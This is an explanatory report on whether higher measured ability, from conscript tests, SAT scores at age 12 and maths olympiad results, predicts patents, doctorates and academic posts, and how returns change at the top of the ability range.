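# Measured cognitive ability and inventive output: what studies of individuals show

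## What do these studies measure, and what counts as a rising or diminishing return?

Since the 1920s psychologists, and more recently economists, have studied how well people's scores on reasoning tests predict what they go on to invent or discover. They take scores from childhood or youth and look for the same people a decade or more later in patent registers, databases of scientific papers and lists of prize winners. Much of the evidence comes from army conscripts in Finland, American schoolchildren who sat a university entrance exam years early, and teenagers who competed in international mathematics contests.

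In all of these groups, high scorers produce more on average. The dispute is about the top of the scale. According to an old and popular claim, ability stops mattering above some threshold, often an IQ of about 120, and other factors determine who makes discoveries. If that claim is wrong, the remaining question is how much each further step in ability adds, and whether those gains grow or shrink. Some AI forecasters are interested in the answer because they want to estimate what a system more able than any human researcher could do.

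Measured ability means a person's test score, which reflects how well they reasoned with shapes, numbers or words on the day of the test. It excludes any talent the test doesn't measure.

### How tests score ability

A raw score, the number of questions someone gets right, means little without other people's scores on the same questions. A percentile is the share of the tested population that a person scores above, so someone at the 90th percentile did better than 90 per cent of the others. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of distance from the average. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and an SD of 15 points, so an IQ of 130 is two SDs above the average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the measures convert as follows.

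| SDs above average | IQ | Percentile | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 115 | 84 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 99.87 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 99.997 | 1 in 32,000 |

Percentiles understate differences in ability at the top of the scale. On a normal curve, a child at the top 1-in-10,000 mark stands about 1.4 SDs above one who only just enters the top 1 per cent, which is as far as the 92nd percentile lies above the average. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, by the psychologists Lubinski and Benbow, puts the start of the top 1 per cent at about IQ 137 and its end beyond 200, so that it covers more than a third of the whole range of ability. Those figures are loose, because with an SD of 15 the normal curve puts the start at 135, and fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200.

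Conscript tests come closest to covering everyone, at least among men. Over 75 per cent of each male cohort in Finland does military service, mostly at around age 20, and every conscript takes a two-hour multiple-choice test with verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial parts. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked these scores to patent records for 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984. They rescaled the raw scores to an average of 100 and an SD of 15 separately for each year of entry into service, because average scores drift between generations (the Flynn effect). They then divided the scale into tenths and split the top tenth in two. Their main results use only the visuospatial part, which resembles a common IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. They preferred it because schooling seems to affect it least. A reform of Finnish schools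 raised verbal scores but not visuospatial ones.

Any test that suits a whole cohort is too easy for its most able members. Above a certain point, called the test ceiling, people get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer reflect differences in ability.

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, avoided the ceiling by using a harder test. He founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and Lubinski and Benbow later directed it. Children of 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test sat the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for pupils four or five years older. Their scores spread about as widely as those of high school students. A mathematics score of 390, roughly the average for high school girls, put a child of that age in the top 1 in 100. A score of 500 marked the top 1 in 200, and 700 the top 1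 in 10,000. Few of the children had studied algebra, so Lubinski and Benbow argue that their SAT scores reflect reasoning more purely than those of older pupils who have been taught the material. The SAT has no spatial section. They estimate that such talent searches therefore miss about half of the top 1 per cent in three-dimensional visualisation, which matters for finding future engineers.

Mathematics contests measure still higher levels of ability, and they look least like an IQ test. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for high school students. Each country sends up to six entrants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. All entrants in a given year face the same problems, so their scores compare well across countries,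 but the selection of entrants is less comparable. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes how students in the United States pass through two national rounds before the best 500 sit a national olympiad. A training camp and further tests then decide the team of six. About 18 million Brazilian students enter that country's contest for public schools, while some other countries draw on a few thousand enthusiasts. An olympiad score therefore has no percentile in the general population, and nobody can say exactly how many SDs above the average a gold medallist is.

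An olympiad score also reflects training. Agarwal and Gaule treat it as a measure of teenage problem-solving capacity, which may come from innate ability, practice or both, and they do not try to separate the two. Contest problems differ from research in ways that could weaken the link between scores and later work. Each problem has a known solution, which entrants must find in a few hours without books or colleagues. A research mathematician also has to choose the question, and may work for years on a conjecture that turns out to be false. Luck on the day adds noise to the scores.

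### What counts as inventive output

The simplest measure is whether a person has ever patented anything. Aghion and colleagues count a man as an inventor if they can match him to at least one application to the European Patent Office by 2012. This misses theorems, trade secrets and ideas that employers chose not to patent. It also misses Finns who moved abroad and patented there, since the records include only applications with a Finnish address. If high scorers emigrate more often, the Finnish data will understate what they produce. A patent names two inventors on average, and the register does not show who had the idea.

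A count of patents measures quantity but gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. Researchers therefore use citations, the number of times later patents or papers refer to a work, as a rough gauge of importance. Aghion and colleagues define a "star inventor" as anyone with a patent that received at least five citations in its first five years, which puts the patent in about the top 5 per cent. For mathematicians, Agarwal and Gaule use papers and citations from the field's main bibliographic database, along with doctorates in mathematics. An olympiad winner who became a brilliant physicist or software engineer scores close to zero on these measures.

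Lubinski and Benbow report doctorates, incomes, patents, and tenure (a permanent post) at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. The doctorates they count include degrees in law and medicine, so a high rate of doctorates indicates academic success but is a rather weak measure of invention. Tenure is a closer measure, because outside experts judge whether the candidate has advanced the field, but it leaves out everyone who does research in industry.

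Prizes reflect other scientists' judgement of which work mattered. Agarwal and colleagues compiled 126 awards, including the Nobel Prizes and the Fields Medal in mathematics, choosing them by daily views of their Wikipedia pages, which favours famous prizes over obscure ones of equal merit. Prizes also often come decades after the teenage test, so recent contestants have had little time to win any. The Fields Medal goes only to people of 40 or younger, which may favour those who succeeded early. There are also very few prizes. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026) lists four winners, two of them former contestants. One different choice by the committee could have changed the contestants' share from a half to a quarter or three quarters.

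Output is very unequal on all of these measures. Among the Finnish men, 4,754 had invented anything, about 13.5 per thousand. Those inventors had a median of one patent and a mean of 1.275, with a standard deviation of 2.651. A spread that large around so low a mean is possible only if a few men had many patents. The typical inventor's best patent drew no citations in five years, and 10.6 per cent of the inventors were stars, about 1.4 men per thousand in the whole sample. Output was also unequal among the olympiad entrants, who were all exceptional as teenagers. Of these, 22 per cent earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1 per cent spoke by invitation at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is a high honour, and 0.2 per cent won a Fields Medal.

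One likely reason is that an inventor needs not only ability but also a technical education, a job in which people patent things, and the wish to do that work. Lacking any one of these can bring a person's output to zero. In the Finnish data, 60 per cent of inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering, against 6 per cent of other men.

The chance of inventing at all needs to be separated from the number of patents each inventor produces. Output per thousand people is the product of the two. In Finland, 13.5 inventors per thousand men times 1.275 patents per inventor gives about 17 patents per thousand men. Ability could raise either number or both. A study that records only whether someone has any patent measures only the first, and will understate the contribution of high scorers if they also patent more often once they start. The chance of inventing also has an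 upper limit of 100 per cent, unlike the number of patents.

### Whole populations and talent searches

Population records, such as the Finnish ones, include people at every level of ability, so a researcher can compare the top with the middle inside a single dataset. But they include few people at the very top. Among 352,668 men, the normal curve predicts about 480 above three SDs and about 35 in the top 1 in 10,000. Even if one in five of those 35 became an inventor, seven inventors would be far too few to show the shape of a curve. The test ceiling probably makes it hard to tell high scorers apart even at levels where there are enough men to study. This is why Aghion and colleagues treat the top 5 per cent as a single group in their main estimates, although its IQs range from about 125 to the highest in the country.

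A talent search can include many more people of very high ability. One cohort of Stanley's study consists of 501 people from the top 1 in 10,000, about 14 times as many as the Finnish sample should contain. But the study has no ordinary children in it, so Lubinski and Benbow have to judge how unusual its members' patents are against an outside base rate, meaning how common an outcome is in the whole population. Their figure, that about 1 per cent of American adults have a patent, comes from a personal communication with another researcher. Participants also had to accept the offer of a test, and most of the first cohort lived in Maryland, many around Baltimore, so they may differ from other children with the same ability.

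Range restriction also affects talent searches. When everyone in a group has similar ability, differences in education, interest and luck account for a larger share of the differences in outcome, and the correlation between score and achievement shrinks. The same happens among olympiad contestants and among scientists at leading universities. A weak correlation in such a group is compatible with ability having a strong effect across the population.

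### Absolute and proportional returns

Returns to ability are the extra output that goes with a given increase in measured ability. Suppose a thousand people who score one SD above average produce 1 patent between them, a thousand people at two SDs produce 2, and a thousand at three SDs produce 4. Returns are rising if they are measured in added patents, which go from 1 to 2, but constant if they are measured in proportional terms, because output doubles at each step.

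The absolute return is the gain in output per SD. Here output rises from 1 patent to 2 and then to 4, so the first step adds 1 patent, the next adds 2, and the absolute return is rising. The proportional return is the factor by which output multiplies per SD. It is constant here because each step doubles output. The points bend upwards on an ordinary graph but form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where every doubling takes up the same height.

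The results would change with a different figure for the top group. With 3 patents at three SDs, the absolute return would be constant at 1 patent per SD, while the proportional return would fall from 2 to 1.5. With 2.5 patents, both would diminish. The threshold claim is stronger than a claim of either kind of diminishing return, since it predicts 2 patents at three SDs, no more than at two. So when someone reports diminishing returns at the top, it matters whether they mean that each SD adds fewer patents or that it multiplies output by less.

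The choice matters most when extrapolating beyond the data. People at six SDs would produce 32 patents per thousand if the original pattern continued by doubling with each SD, but only 10 if it continued by adding 2 per SD.

Published studies report their findings both as ratios and as differences. Aghion and colleagues find that men at the extreme top of the scale are five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. In their regressions, which account for family background, men in the top 5 per cent are 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than men near the middle. The University of Bath's *Invisible Geniuses*, a summary of the olympiad research for general readers, uses proportions. Each extra point at the olympiad goes with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.5 per cent more citations over a lifetime. Compounded over ten points, that would be about 29 per cent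 more papers and 55 per cent more citations. These returns are per contest point, so they cannot be compared with the Finnish figures without knowing how many points make up one SD of ability in the general population.

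## Do test scores predict who invents in the United States and Denmark?

High scorers are more likely to become inventors in the United States and Denmark, as they are in Finland. But American children with equal scores become inventors at very different rates depending on their parents' income, and in Denmark much of the high scorers' advantage comes from their being more likely to earn a doctorate.

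### American schoolchildren

No test in the United States covers a whole generation the way Finland's conscript test does. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Chetty, Bell and colleagues (2019) instead combined three sets of records. They matched the names on patents to federal tax records, identifying 1.2 million inventors. Because parents list their children on tax returns, they could also see how much the younger inventors' families had earned. For children at public schools in New York City, they added maths scores from third grade (age eight or nine) to eighth grade (about 13).

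The tax records include women, whom the Nordic conscript tests mostly miss. But the scores come from a single city and leave out private schools, where many of New York's richest families send their children. A maths test for eight-year-olds is also a cruder measure than a two-hour test at 20. It probably has a low ceiling, and a child can drop far down the ranking because of a bad morning.

Children of parents in the top 1 per cent by income were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Third-grade maths scores predict who invents, and the rate climbs fastest near the top of the scale, but it climbs much less for poor children. According to Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group at Harvard, low-income pupils in the top 5 per cent were no more likely to invent than affluent pupils who scored below average. If scores follow a normal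 curve, the average child in the top 5 per cent is about 2 SDs above the mean, so an average lead of at least 2 SDs in measured ability raised the chance of inventing no more than having well-off parents did. This compares poor children with rich ones, so scores may still matter among poor children.

The top band is 5 per cent wide, as in Finland, so we can't infer the American curve's shape within that band from any steepening on the way into it.

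Chetty and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children would close if both groups had the same test scores. Suppose, for example, that 4 in 1,000 affluent children and 1 in 1,000 poor children become inventors, a gap of 3. The method gives extra weight to poor children who scored well, until the poor group has the same distribution of scores as the affluent one. If the weighted group's rate is 2 in 1,000, scores account for one third of the gap. Third-grade scores accounted for a little under a third of the actual gap and eighth-grade scores for half. Opportunity Insights attributes the increase to low-income children falling steadily behind.

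Part of that rise may come from measurement error. Tests tend to be more reliable for older children, and errors in a score hide some of the difference in ability. A less reliable test at eight would therefore explain too little of the gap even if no child gained or lost ground afterwards. But the poorer children did lose ground, and a score at 13 reflects five more years of unequal schooling and home life.

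The same concern applies to conscripts, who take their test at 18 or 20. A strong link between their scores and their later patents may partly reflect an upbringing that helped with both. The visuospatial scores from Finland should be less affected, but they also come from adults.

Half of the gap in patenting between children from rich and poor families remains among children with the same eighth-grade scores. But at the colleges whose students patent most, such as MIT and Caltech, students from poor and rich families go on to patent at fairly similar rates. Opportunity Insights infers that the causes lie mostly in childhood, before people start work. However, the poor students at MIT are a select group who have already got past whatever stopped other children with the same third-grade scores.

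### Growing up near inventors

Chetty and colleagues think that many able children never meet an inventor. They studied families who moved, and found that children who moved to an area with many inventors while young were more likely to become inventors themselves. Families who choose such areas may be unusual in other ways, perhaps more ambitious or more interested in technology. That would explain why movers differ from other families, but it explains less well why the child's age at the move should matter.

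It also doesn't explain which fields the children invent in. Those who grew up around inventors in one field of technology tended to patent in that same field. Among people now living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, are especially likely to patent in medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area did so, while the number of local men inventing in it made no such difference. Good schools or high general ability ought to raise a child's chances in every field, so role models and personal contacts are a better explanation for these narrow effects.

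This makes it risky to read a score as a measure of inventive talent. Suppose one high scorer in five grows up among inventors, and 20 in 1,000 of that group patent while none of the others do. The register will then show 4 inventors per 1,000 high scorers, a fifth of the rate among those who grew up around inventors. But the observed link can also overstate the effect of ability alone, because high scorers more often have parents and neighbours who would have helped them whatever their score. These errors have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which is larger.

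### Danish conscripts and the doctorate

Denmark's records are much closer to Finland's. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) uses the Børge Prien test, which conscripts take at 18. Scores for about 500,000 men can be linked to their education, father's income and patents at the European Patent Office. The paper matches about three quarters of the inventors on Danish patents to the registers, around 10,000 people between 2001 and 2013. Akcigit also worked on the Finnish study.

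Fewer of those inventors have a test score, because the test data begin in 1995 and cover only men. A man who took the test at 18 in 1995 was 36 in 2013, and one who took it at 18 in 2005 was 26. The Danish data therefore link ability to early patents and miss most of each man's career.

The most detailed Danish evidence concerns doctorates. Almost nobody in the lowest percentile of measured ability enrols in a PhD, compared with about 0.5 per cent of people in the middle of the scale and 6 to 7 per cent in the top percentile. Akcigit and colleagues describe the relationship as convex, meaning that each further percentile adds more than the one before.

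Percentiles exaggerate that bend because they compress differences at the top, but the bend remains after converting to SDs. The average man in the top percentile is about 2.7 SDs above the middle, and the average man in the bottom percentile is equally far below it. The chance of starting a PhD rises by half a percentage point from the bottom percentile to the middle, and by about 6 points from the middle to the top percentile. The second rise multiplies the chance by 12 to 14, which would be a factor of about 2.6 per SD if the factor were the same all the way up. Three points are too few to tell whether it is, and the data group everyone in the top percentile together, so they don't distinguish a man at 1 in 100 from a man at 1 in 10,000.

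A father's income also predicts PhD enrolment, independently of his son's score. The correlation between income and score is only 0.18, so many high scorers have poor fathers. Even among men who scored in the top 1 per cent and whose fathers were among the richest 5 per cent, about 90 per cent never started a PhD, so money is not the only obstacle. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that many people who could do research would rather do something else.

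Among Danes, 9.8 per cent of PhD holders have a patent, compared with 0.7 per cent of college graduates and roughly 0.3 per cent of people who never went to college. When Akcigit and colleagues included both scores and education in a regression, higher scorers still invented more often, so ability seems to have some link with invention beyond helping people into a PhD. But the regression estimates an average slope, so it can't show whether the slope changes among the highest scorers.

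A rough calculation indicates how large a difference education alone could produce. If 6.5 per cent of men in the top percentile earn PhDs and patent at the usual rate for PhD holders, they account for about 6 inventors per 1,000 men. If everyone else in that percentile patents at the college graduates' rate, they add 6 to 7 more, for a total of about 13. In the middle of the scale, PhD holders account for about 0.5 per 1,000, and the others add about 3 if they patent at the rate of people without college, for a total of just under 4. The ratio is between three and four, compared with five to six for the extreme top in Finland. We would expect the lower ratio if ability also matters among people with the same education. The calculation is only rough because some students drop out and the patent rates include women and older people.

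Denmark also had something like an experiment from 2002, when the government required universities to take more PhD students. The yearly intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 by 2012. Before the change, the average entrant was at the 83rd percentile on the conscript test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, so universities were already recruiting below the extreme top. Over the next ten years that average fell by about 6 percentile points. The larger cohorts produced more patents in total but fewer per person.

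Akcigit and colleagues infer that the extra students were less talented than those who would have got in anyway. That is plausible, but the new places were concentrated in science, technology, medicine and computing, so the mix of subjects changed along with the scores. The men with scores in the earliest cohorts may also be atypical. The test data begin in 1995, so those who started a PhD in the late 1990s must have taken the test well after 18.

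### What the Danish model assumes about the top

Akcigit and colleagues built an economic model around these facts in order to compare ways of spending public money on research. Each person in it has a level of talent, some family money, and a taste for research or for other work. Universities have a fixed number of PhD places and fill them with the most talented people who want one and can afford it. A researcher's output of ideas, q, is

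q = φ × z^η × a^(1−η)

where z is talent, a is lab equipment, φ is the share of ideas that succeed, and η is the weight of talent relative to equipment. They estimate η at about 0.72. More talented researchers buy more equipment, in proportion to their talent, so in the end someone with twice the talent produces twice the ideas.

IQ enters the model only as a ranking. Akcigit and colleagues choose the model's settings so that, among other things, the average PhD student stands at the 83rd percentile and the correlation between sons' ranks and fathers' incomes matches the data. To convert ranks into amounts of talent, they assume that talent follows a Pareto distribution, which has many more extreme cases than a normal curve. They set the distribution's shape parameter at 2.217, without using patent data, so that researchers' incomes in the model vary as widely as those of real PhD holders.

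The assumed distribution implies that a researcher at the 1-in-100 mark has about six times the talent of the median person, and one at the 1-in-10,000 mark has eight times the talent of the 1-in-100 researcher. If these ranks are converted to SDs on a normal curve, output multiplies by about 2.1 per SD between the median and the top 1 per cent, and by about 4.4 per SD from there to the top 1 in 10,000. This steep rise in proportional returns shouldn't count as evidence that inventive returns rise, because it follows from an assumed distribution and a spread of incomes, which also depend on things like management jobs and medical pay.

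The model also simplifies who gets a PhD place. Its groups imply that nobody below about the 66th percentile starts a PhD and that everyone above it has the same chance, about 3 per cent. Among real Danish men, some at the median do enrol, and those in the top percentile enrol at about twice the model's rate. This may not matter much for comparing subsidies, but it matters a great deal for the question of returns to ability, because the model leaves out the rise in enrolment among the most able.

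In the model, spending about 0.25 per cent of national income increases innovation by 9.6 per cent if it subsidises education, 6.4 per cent if it subsidises research and development, and 3.8 per cent if it adds PhD places. Education subsidies do best because people in the model who have the talent and the wish to do research but cannot afford the training outnumber researchers two to one. Chetty and colleagues' results also imply that a lot of talent is wasted, but at a much earlier age. A PhD grant comes too late for a child who lost interest in science at 12 because nobody around her worked in it.

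### How the records compare

Sweden and Norway also test conscripts and keep detailed registers, so economists could make the same comparison there. The table shows the American and Danish data alongside the Finnish data.

| | United States | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at testing | 8 or 9, with later scores up to about 13 | 18 | About 20 |
| Kind of test | School maths, New York City public schools | Military reasoning test, men only | Military test, mainly the visuospatial part, men only |
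| Number of inventors | 1.2 million nationally, far fewer with scores | About 10,000, fewer with scores | 4,754, all with scores |
| Finest band at the top | Top 5 per cent | Top 1 per cent for PhDs, an average slope for inventing | Top 5 per cent in the main estimates |
| Can show | How far children with equal scores differ by family income | How scores relate to taking a PhD, and to inventing at a given level of education | Invention rates across the whole range of male ability |
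| Cannot show | Differences within the top 5 per cent | Whether inventing rises faster at the top, or patents later in a career | Differences within the top 5 per cent, or patents by men who emigrated |

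## Do ability differences within the top 1 per cent still matter?

The Finnish, Danish and American records group together everyone in the top 1 per cent, or even the top 5 per cent. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), the talent search that Julian Stanley began in 1971, allows comparisons within the top 1 per cent. Most of its participants had scored at that level by the age of 13, and researchers have followed some of them into their late forties. Within the top 1 per cent, higher scorers later earned more doctorates, patents and senior university posts. The evidence is firmer for doctorates than for patents, and many of the children received extra teaching because of their scores.

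### Why give 12-year-olds an exam for school leavers?

Stanley wanted to help able children as well as study them, by teaching them "only what they don't already know". Benbow ran the study at Iowa State University from 1986, and in 1998 she and Lubinski moved it to Vanderbilt University. By then its name was misleading, because the searches had looked for verbal as well as mathematical talent since the late 1970s. The researchers plan to contact participants at ages 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65. Lubinski and Benbow describe five cohorts, the last of which they recruited differently, from graduate schools.

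| Cohort | People | Recruited | Age | How they qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 12–13 | Top 1 in 100: SAT maths 390 or verbal 370 |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | 12 | Top 1 in 200: maths 500 or verbal 430 |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | 12 | Top 1 in 10,000: maths 700 or verbal 630 |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | 12–14 | Top 3 per cent on part of an ordinary school test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | Enrolled in a leading American graduate programme in maths, science or engineering |

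In the first three cohorts, a child needed a high score in only one subject to qualify. Some members of the third cohort therefore had maths scores far below the top 1 in 10,000.

Psychologists call Stanley's method above-level testing. Testing the children once they have grown up works less well, because many of them then get the maximum score on tests for adults. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, surveyed 320 members of the third cohort at about 23, when some had taken the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American entrance test for postgraduate study. Of the 125 who gave a quantitative score, 86 had the maximum, which fewer than 2 in 100 candidates normally reach. A researcher with only those results could not rank the 86 and might wrongly conclude that their differences in ability didn't matter. The SAT at 12 had separated the group much better, with maths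 scores averaging 729 among children who were strongest in maths and 556 among those who were strongest verbally.

Matthew Makel, a researcher at Duke University's talent search, told Medical Xpress in *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016) that the same test given a year or two later would not have distinguished such children from many of their peers. Even at 12, a few of them score close to the SAT's maximum of 800, so the study still can't measure the most extreme differences.

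A high SAT score at 12 might reflect ambitious parents or early tuition more than reasoning. Lubinski and colleagues had one independent check, the scores of 108 members of the third cohort who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices at about 13. Like the visuospatial part of the Finnish conscript test, Raven's uses patterns of shapes, with no words or algebra. The children averaged 29.0 points, about 1.2 SDs above the average of 21.7 (SD 5.9) in a sample of 261 American undergraduates, who were several years older.

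### Comparing quarters of the top 1 per cent

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into quarters by the sum of their maths and verbal scores. More than 25 years after the test, they checked who had a doctorate, a scientific paper, a literary publication, a patent, or an income in the country's top 5 per cent. About 1 per cent of Americans have a patent, fewer than 1 per cent have published a scientific paper, and fewer than 2 per cent hold a doctorate. Even the lowest quarter did much better than that, and the highest quarter did much better than the lowest.

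In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) divided 1,975 people tested in the 1970s into quarters by maths score. By age 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in maths and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked universities than the bottom quarter. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) cite this result against the claim by Muller and colleagues (2005) that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful careers in science.

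Lubinski and Benbow measure the gap between the top and bottom quarters with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another earn doctorates, the odds are 3 to 7 and 1 to 1, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers usually add a 95 per cent interval, a range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and treat a difference as established only if that range excludes 1.

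The published doctorate rates can be used to calculate odds ratios between groups further apart in ability than neighbouring quarters. In the first two cohorts, 28 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women had earned doctorates, or about 27 per cent overall. The table compares these cohorts with children in the top 1 in 10,000, including a separate group found by Duke University. Doctorates again include degrees in law and medicine.

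| Group | People | With a doctorate | Odds ratio against cohorts 1 and 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPY cohorts 1 and 2 | 1,975 | 27% | 1 |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000 | 259 | 37% | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) |
| SMPY cohort 3, 2021 figure | 320 | 44% | 2.2 (1.7 to 2.8) |
| SMPY cohort 3, 2006 figure | 380 | 52% | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.8) |

The two figures for the third cohort probably differ because the researchers counted in different ways. The samples overlap, and 57 of the 60 extra people in the 2006 sample would need a doctorate to explain the difference. On any of these figures, children in the top 1 in 10,000 earned doctorates at a higher rate than other children in the top 1 per cent. An odds ratio of 3 here means that the chance of earning one roughly doubled, from 27 to 52 per cent, not that it tripled.

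Patents separate the groups less clearly. In a sample of 563 people, mostly in the top 1 in 200, 11.5 per cent (65 people) had a patent by age 48. In the third cohort of 320 people, about 15 per cent had one by their late thirties. The odds ratio is 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.1, so the difference could be chance. The comparison may understate the gap, because the 563 had about ten more years in which to patent. It may also overstate the gap, because men patented far more often than women and made up three quarters of the third cohort's survey respondents, against 63 per cent in the first two cohorts. The patent rate at Duke was lower than in either group, at 9 per cent. Patents therefore give only weak evidence of a rise between the top 1 in 200 and the top 1 in 10,000, although Wai and colleagues found a significant rise across the top 1 per cent as a whole.

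University posts are clearer evidence, though few people get them. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people in the top 1 per cent for 25 years. According to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13*, 18 of them held tenure-track posts in maths or science at the top 50 American universities. Their maths scores at 13 averaged 697, and the lowest was 580. About half of all children in the top 1 per cent for maths score between 390 and 500, so if score differences above 390 didn't matter, several of the 18 should have scored in that range. SMPY recruited extra high scorers, so we would expect fewer of the 18 to have done so. But even if only a third of the 2,409 had scored below 500, the chance of all 18 coming from the rest by luck would be less than 1 in 1,000.

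### Comparing people who hold the same degree

A high score at 13 might lead to patents only because it helps a child get into a better school, then a better university, then a doctoral programme, where the training and contacts lead to the patent. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* by comparing people with the same qualifications.

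One study grouped 1,586 participants in the top 1 per cent by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), then divided each group into quarters by SAT maths score at age 13. In all three groups, the share who had a patent or a scientific paper by middle age rose with the score. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar results hold after adjusting for the quality of the university.

Comparing only people with doctorates probably understates the total effect of ability, because it leaves out how ability helps people earn a doctorate. People who earn one with lower scores may also have more drive or better support, which would narrow the gap between them and higher scorers. But doctorates can be in different fields, such as law or physics. If higher scorers in maths more often choose physics, some of the rise in inventive output reflects their field rather than how well they work in it.

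The Danish regression, which includes both education and test scores, also links higher scores to more inventive output among men across the whole range of ability. Park and colleagues find that the link persists within the top 1 per cent. Neither study can show how much of it would remain if the higher scorers had received only ordinary schooling.

### One child in 10,000

The third cohort contains the most able children in SMPY, and the researchers' descriptions of them can mislead. Lubinski and colleagues reported in 2001 that the 320 children had an average estimated IQ of 186. They assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 was the cutoff for the top 1 per cent, about 2.32 SDs above average, and counted every 141 points above it as one more SD. A child with 729 in maths and 473 in verbal has 402 extra points, or 2.85 SDs, for a total of 5.2 SDs above average. At their 16 IQ points per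 SD, this is an IQ of about 183.

On a normal curve, only about one person in 8 million would score that high, and the United States doesn't have enough 12-year-olds to supply 185 of them in four years. The error probably comes from treating 141 points as one SD, when that was the spread among children already in the top 3 per cent. Scores in the whole population vary more, so 141 points must be less than one SD. The rarity of the qualifying score is a safer guide, and it puts the 1-in-10,000 mark at about 3.7 SDs, or an IQ of 156. Anyone who used the estimated IQs to work out the gain in achievement per SD would get too low a figure, because they would divide the same gain by too many SDs.

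In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) checked whether the third cohort was unusual by looking up 259 other people online when they were about 40. Duke's Talent Identification Program had identified these people with the same kind of test, and they too had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13.

| Outcome by about 40 | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
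| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed paper | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

Both groups far exceed the national rates of about 1 per cent for patents and 2 per cent for doctorates, but they differ from each other on several measures. The gap in patents is 6 percentage points and its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, is about 2.7 points, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The gap in tenure at research-intensive universities, about 24 people in SMPY and 11 at Duke, is smaller relative to its standard error. The publication gap favours the Duke group, so that group was not less successful on every measure.

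The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the broad claim that children at this level do remarkably well than for precise figures such as a 15 per cent chance of a patent. It is also not fully independent, because Lubinski and Benbow co-wrote it, as they did the other SMPY papers discussed here.

### Against students in leading graduate programmes

Lubinski and colleagues also compared 380 members of the third cohort with 586 members of the fifth, who had been first- or second-year graduate students in top-ranked American programmes in engineering, maths or physical science. SMPY had picked the third cohort at age 12 using a single test, whereas universities had picked the graduate students at about 24, after years of college grades, references and visible interest in science. When the researchers surveyed both groups in 2003 and 2004, the third-cohort members averaged 33.6 years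 old and the former graduate students 35.4.

Similar proportions of the talent-search and graduate-student groups held tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. Of those who did, 21.7 per cent of the talent-search group were already full professors, against 6.5 per cent of the graduate-student group. Those percentages seem to represent 5 people out of 23 and 2 out of 31, so the difference is suggestive at best.

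Of the former graduate students, 26.6 per cent had a patent, compared with 14.5 per cent of the talent-search group. Some of the talent-search group had qualified only on their verbal score, but the rate among those who qualified on maths was still significantly lower than the graduate students' rate, at 19.0 per cent. The talent-search group also had a lower doctorate rate, at 52 per cent against 78, as we would expect, since everyone in the other group had already started graduate school.

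Lubinski and colleagues stress a broader measure, which counts anyone with a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a tenure-track post at a top-50 university. In the talent-search group, 43 per cent met it, compared with 30 per cent of the comparison group. Physics and engineering students rarely become physicians, so including medical degrees favours the talent-search group.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of ability, since the graduate students were very able too. The men among them averaged 750 out of 800 on the quantitative GRE. Choosing a technical career seems to raise the chance of patenting more than the talent-search group's extra ability did. Some of the difference may come from effort. Men in the graduate-student group worked about 51 hours a week, compared with 48 for men in the talent-search group, but too few people worked in any one career for the researchers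 to test whether hours mattered.

### How the pattern of abilities predicts the field

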